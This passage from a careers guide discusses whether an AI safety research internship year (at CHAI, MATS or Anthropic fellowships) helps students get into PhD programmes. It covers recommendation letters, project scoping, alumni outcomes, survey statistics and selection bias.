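A submission under review can also help. The student should list it on their CV as under review and, if the conference allows it, post a preprint so that admissions readers can look at it. The supervisor should mention the submission in their letter, as Freedman advised. ICLR usually publishes its reviews in November, so a supervisor who waits until then can also report any strong scores.

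The other cohorts fit the December deadlines badly. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship apply by June 7th*, the autumn cohort was due to finish on 4 December, after MIT's deadline and just before many others. Winter fellowships start in January, which is too late to help with the application, but they let someone with offers try full-time research before replying in April. A student who needs much more than six months of research would do better to take a two-year research assistant post and apply in its second autumn, which delays the PhD by another year.

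### Getting a useful letter

The person who sees an intern's work every day is often too junior to write the most persuasive recommendation letter. Gleave advises students who work with PhD students or postdocs to get a professor to take them on officially and to meet that professor regularly. A CHAI intern could ask their mentor in the first week which professor advises the project, and whether the intern could present to that professor once a month. The mentor and the professor might then write a joint letter, combining the mentor's detailed account of the work with the signature of a professor whose name the reader knows.

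At a company or nonprofit, there may be no professor to write a PhD reference. Before accepting, the intern should find out whether the mentor is willing to write one and has done so before. The other two letters should preferably come from academics, including one who has supervised the student's research.

Gleave thinks doing great research is the best way to impress a supervisor, but that preparing carefully for meetings also helps. Before each meeting, the intern could write a one-page note on what they tried, what happened, what they think it means and what they want to do next. The note should also record which ideas were the intern's and which parts a coding agent did. By October these notes will give the referee plenty of specific examples.

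### Narrowing the project and judging fit

In a 12-week internship, the simplest version of the experiment should produce some result by about the fourth week. If it hasn't, the project is probably too big, and the intern should cut it to one model, one dataset and one claim. The same applies if the remaining experiments would need more computing than the programme provides, or if the intern can't write a plausible abstract by the halfway point.

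Dropping a project makes sense early on if another group has just published the same result, or if neither the intern nor the mentor can explain what anyone would learn from a positive or a negative answer. After the halfway point, less than six weeks remain for a new project, so writing up a smaller version of the old one is nearly always better. A careful negative result can still make a workshop paper. If the mentor keeps cancelling meetings, the intern should ask the programme's staff for a second mentor straight away, because they may otherwise finish without a paper or a recommendation letter.

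Students can test their fit for research before the year begins. yeedrag describes an assessment for the Astra Fellowship in which applicants had five hours to form hypotheses on a set topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Students can try the same exercise on their own over a weekend, using a question from a recent paper.

During the internship, interns can write down the result they expect before each experiment and later check how often they were right. If their guesses improve and the mentor starts to take up their suggestions, they may well be suited to leading research. Someone who enjoys the coding but is happy for others to choose the experiments may be better suited to engineering. In the last two weeks, it is worth asking the mentor directly whether they would take the intern on as a PhD student, and if not, why. Mentors tend to be polite, so a hesitant answer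 probably means no.

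## What former interns went on to do

CHAI seems to have published outcomes for only one group of its interns. CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) lists nine people who had each spent a semester on their own project, mentored by a PhD student. Chris Cundy had joined Stanford's AI lab as a PhD student, and Beth Barnes had taken a job at DeepMind. The announcement gives no destination for the other seven.

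CHAI's *Our People* page lists two of the seven. Steven Wang worked at CHAI as a research engineer from 2018 to 2021, then left for a master's at ETH Zurich. Alex Turner returned to CHAI as a research fellow in 2022 and later joined Google DeepMind. All the current research fellows on the page have PhDs, so Turner probably had one by 2022, but he may have started it before his internship.

At least one of the nine went on to a PhD, and as many as seven may have. CHAI offered Cundy and Barnes as examples, presumably because they had done well.

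### Nanda, Freedman and Casper

Neel Nanda took an internship year, and it led to a job instead of a PhD. As he finished his maths degree at Cambridge, he was choosing between a master's and quantitative finance, where he had enjoyed several summer internships. After a call with 80,000 Hours, he spent the year interning at DeepMind, CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. By the end of the year he was more convinced that AI risks were pressing, and he could picture himself working on them for a long time. He joined Chris Olah's interpretability team at Anthropic, left after a few months to work independently, and joined DeepMind in 2022.

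The year worked well as a test of fit, even though Nanda never did a PhD. It helped him less in choosing his first job. He now thinks joining Anthropic was a great decision made for the wrong reasons. He gave too little weight to having an excellent mentor and to how much interpretability excited him, and he worried too much about committing to a topic, when switching later isn't very hard. An intern choosing between offers could easily make the same mistakes. 80,000 Hours tells his story on a page where it invites readers to apply for its advice, so it had little reason to pick someone whose year didn't help their career.

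Rachel Freedman took longer, graduating from Duke University in 2017 and beginning her PhD research at Berkeley in 2019, according to her website. She told the 2021 AI Safety Support panel that the break gave her extra time to teach herself mathematics and other technical subjects, partly from free online courses. But a paper of hers won an honourable mention at AAAI, a large AI conference, in early 2018, so she must have done much of that work at Duke or very soon after leaving. Her break therefore seems to have done more to fill a gap in her technical background than to start her research record.

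Stephen Casper didn't take a year out. When Harvard's student newspaper profiled him in December of his final year, he hoped to be in graduate school the following autumn (Abugov and Shang, 2020, *Stephen M. Casper*). His fallback was to work as a machine learning engineer for a few years. He had already been writing deep learning papers for some time, and by November 2021 he was a first-year PhD student at MIT. He had worked with CHAI before the PhD, according to AI Frontiers' *Stephen Casper*, so he must have done so during his undergraduate degree or in the summer after it. He has since finished the PhD and become an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School.

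Casper's supervisor at MIT was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had been a PhD student at CHAI until 2020. It isn't clear whether that connection helped Casper get his place. Still, a PhD student near the end of their degree may be hiring their own students two years later, which is a reason not to dismiss a mentor for being junior.

Luke Bailey did research at CHAI during his degree at Harvard, before starting a PhD at Stanford (*Luke Bailey*). Students with a summer or two left before they graduate may be able to get the same experience without taking an extra year.

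None of these people clearly took an internship year and then started a PhD. Cundy might have, but CHAI doesn't mention what he was doing before his internship.

### MATS and Anthropic fellows

The larger programmes publish more, though mostly about jobs and papers.

| Group | People covered | Published something | In a PhD | Other work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, first four programmes, surveyed in 2024 | 72, a 46% response rate | 68% | Not reported | 49% working or interning in AI alignment, 29% researching independently |
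| MATS extension, April to July 2024 | 18 of 36, about five months later | 75% | 22% | 33% researching independently, 17% unemployed |
| MATS, all cohorts, surveyed in 2025 | 123, response rate not reported | About 64% | Not reported | Mostly at AI safety organisations |
| Anthropic fellows since early 2025 | More than 200 | Over 65% | Not reported | Over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic |

The only PhD figure in the table comes from four people out of 18, and some of those four may have enrolled before they joined MATS. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between 6% and 48%. MATS found that a PhD was a more realistic goal than a job at a leading AI company. Two people had planned to enter or continue a PhD and did so, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading company and did.

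Work counted as "published" ranges from forum posts to papers at top conferences. In the 2024 survey, the most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. An admissions committee would give such a post much less weight than a conference paper. In the 2025 survey, about a third of the 106 people whose answers MATS could match to a cohort had a paper at a top conference. The employment figures from that survey are harder to trust because the table of results shows 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the text beneath it gives a range of 50% to 80% or more.

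MATS also tracks publications directly, so these figures don't depend on who answers a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* shows that 146 of 199 fellows in its fifth to seventh cohorts, or 73%, have published at least once. But in the ninth cohort, whose members had about six months to publish, only 12 of 87 had done so. Students who start a project in June also have about six months before the December deadlines, so most of them will depend on their recommendation letters. MATS may help with those, since 21 people in the 2025 survey said a reference from their mentor had helped their career.

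Cohort size and how recently fellows finished also affect Anthropic's results. The programme began with 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and more than 80% of them produced papers. The current figure of over 65% covers far more people, many of whom finished recently. According to an earlier Anthropic job listing, over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. This is compatible with 35% joining, because some people turn offers down. Since over a third join Anthropic and others go to other safety organisations, probably only a minority start a PhD straight afterwards.

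### When it goes badly

Three of the 18 people in the MATS extension follow-up had no paid work, academic or otherwise, five months after the extension ended. MATS called these cases a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme. It found that people got stuck when they had no backup plan, lacked technical skills or research experience, or struggled to move from a supervised programme into industry.

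MATS asked alumni in 2024 whether the programme had harmed their careers. Many said no. One called the experience slightly negative because it had made them feel they had no place in the field, though they wondered whether that was worth finding out. Another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job. A third, who was already doing a PhD, said that leaving temporarily for unrelated work had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor.

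MATS says in its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In the 2024 survey the total was 78%, but more than a third of those people were working independently. MATS includes independent research in its success figures, but this work can be precarious. One former fellow had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

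Students can reduce this risk by applying for PhDs and jobs while a programme is still paying them, and by deciding in advance what they will do if every application fails. Supervision matters too, as alumni got the least from mentors who had little time or little mentoring experience.

People whose year went badly are probably less likely to answer a survey about it. A 46% response rate means that MATS had about 157 alumni at the time, of whom 49 reported a publication. The share of all alumni who had published could therefore be anywhere from 31%, if no nonrespondents had, to 85%, if all of them had.

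### Why good results don't prove that the year helped

Programmes pick people who were likely to do well anyway. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, says in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that in practice applicants need some tangible research output to get in.

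What fellows did before MATS also helps predict whether they publish afterwards. MATS built a statistical model from application data to predict which fellows would publish. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, the model ranked the one who published higher 72% to 78% of the time. In the two most recent cohorts it covered, the strongest predictor was a fellow's earlier publication record. MATS tested the model on the same fellows it had used to build it, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

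A made-up example shows how much difference selection can make. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme that has no effect. 200 are strong applicants with a 60% chance of getting into a good PhD, and the other 800 have a 10% chance. The programme takes 50 people, 40 of them strong. About 25 of the 50 will get a good PhD place, compared with about 175 of the 950 it rejected. The programme can truthfully advertise a success rate of 50%, against 18% for the people it turned down.

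Suppose the programme helped none of its 50 alumni, but 25 succeeded anyway. If 20 of those 25 reply to an alumni survey and only 10 of the other 25 do, the success rate among those who reply is 67%, compared with 50% among all alumni. The survey's response rate is 60%, which is higher than MATS's in 2024.

Research programmes probably do help, and many alumni think so. In a 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But that figure combines two different answers, and it's hard for people to know what they would have done otherwise. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into research.

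A fairer test would compare people who just got in with people who just missed out. MATS, for example, put about 63 applicants on its waiting list for summer 2026. It found that application data explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar enough for this comparison to make sense. Researchers have studied early-career science grants this way. No AI safety programme appears to have published such a comparison, although most already have the application scores, and careers are often public.

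A comparison using a single cohort, with about 60 people on each side, would reliably detect only a difference of more than about 20 percentage points in the share who start a PhD. It would also measure the effect on borderline applicants, who may gain more than the strongest ones because they have fewer alternatives.

### Evidence from other sciences

The admissions study by Xiang and colleagues does have a comparison group. It found that applicants from mentored research schemes were 8 percentage points more likely to get an offer. If the schemes caused the whole difference, a student applying to ten similar programmes would get 0.8 more offers on average, which could easily justify a year's delay.

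Some of the difference is probably due to selection, though. Most of the students had also joined a scheme during their degree, so they gained the experience without delaying their PhD. Someone who already has research experience from their degree would probably gain less from another year. The benefit could be larger in AI, where admissions committees expect more research than in most sciences. The study includes only PhD applicants, so it leaves out anyone who tried research, disliked it and decided not to apply.
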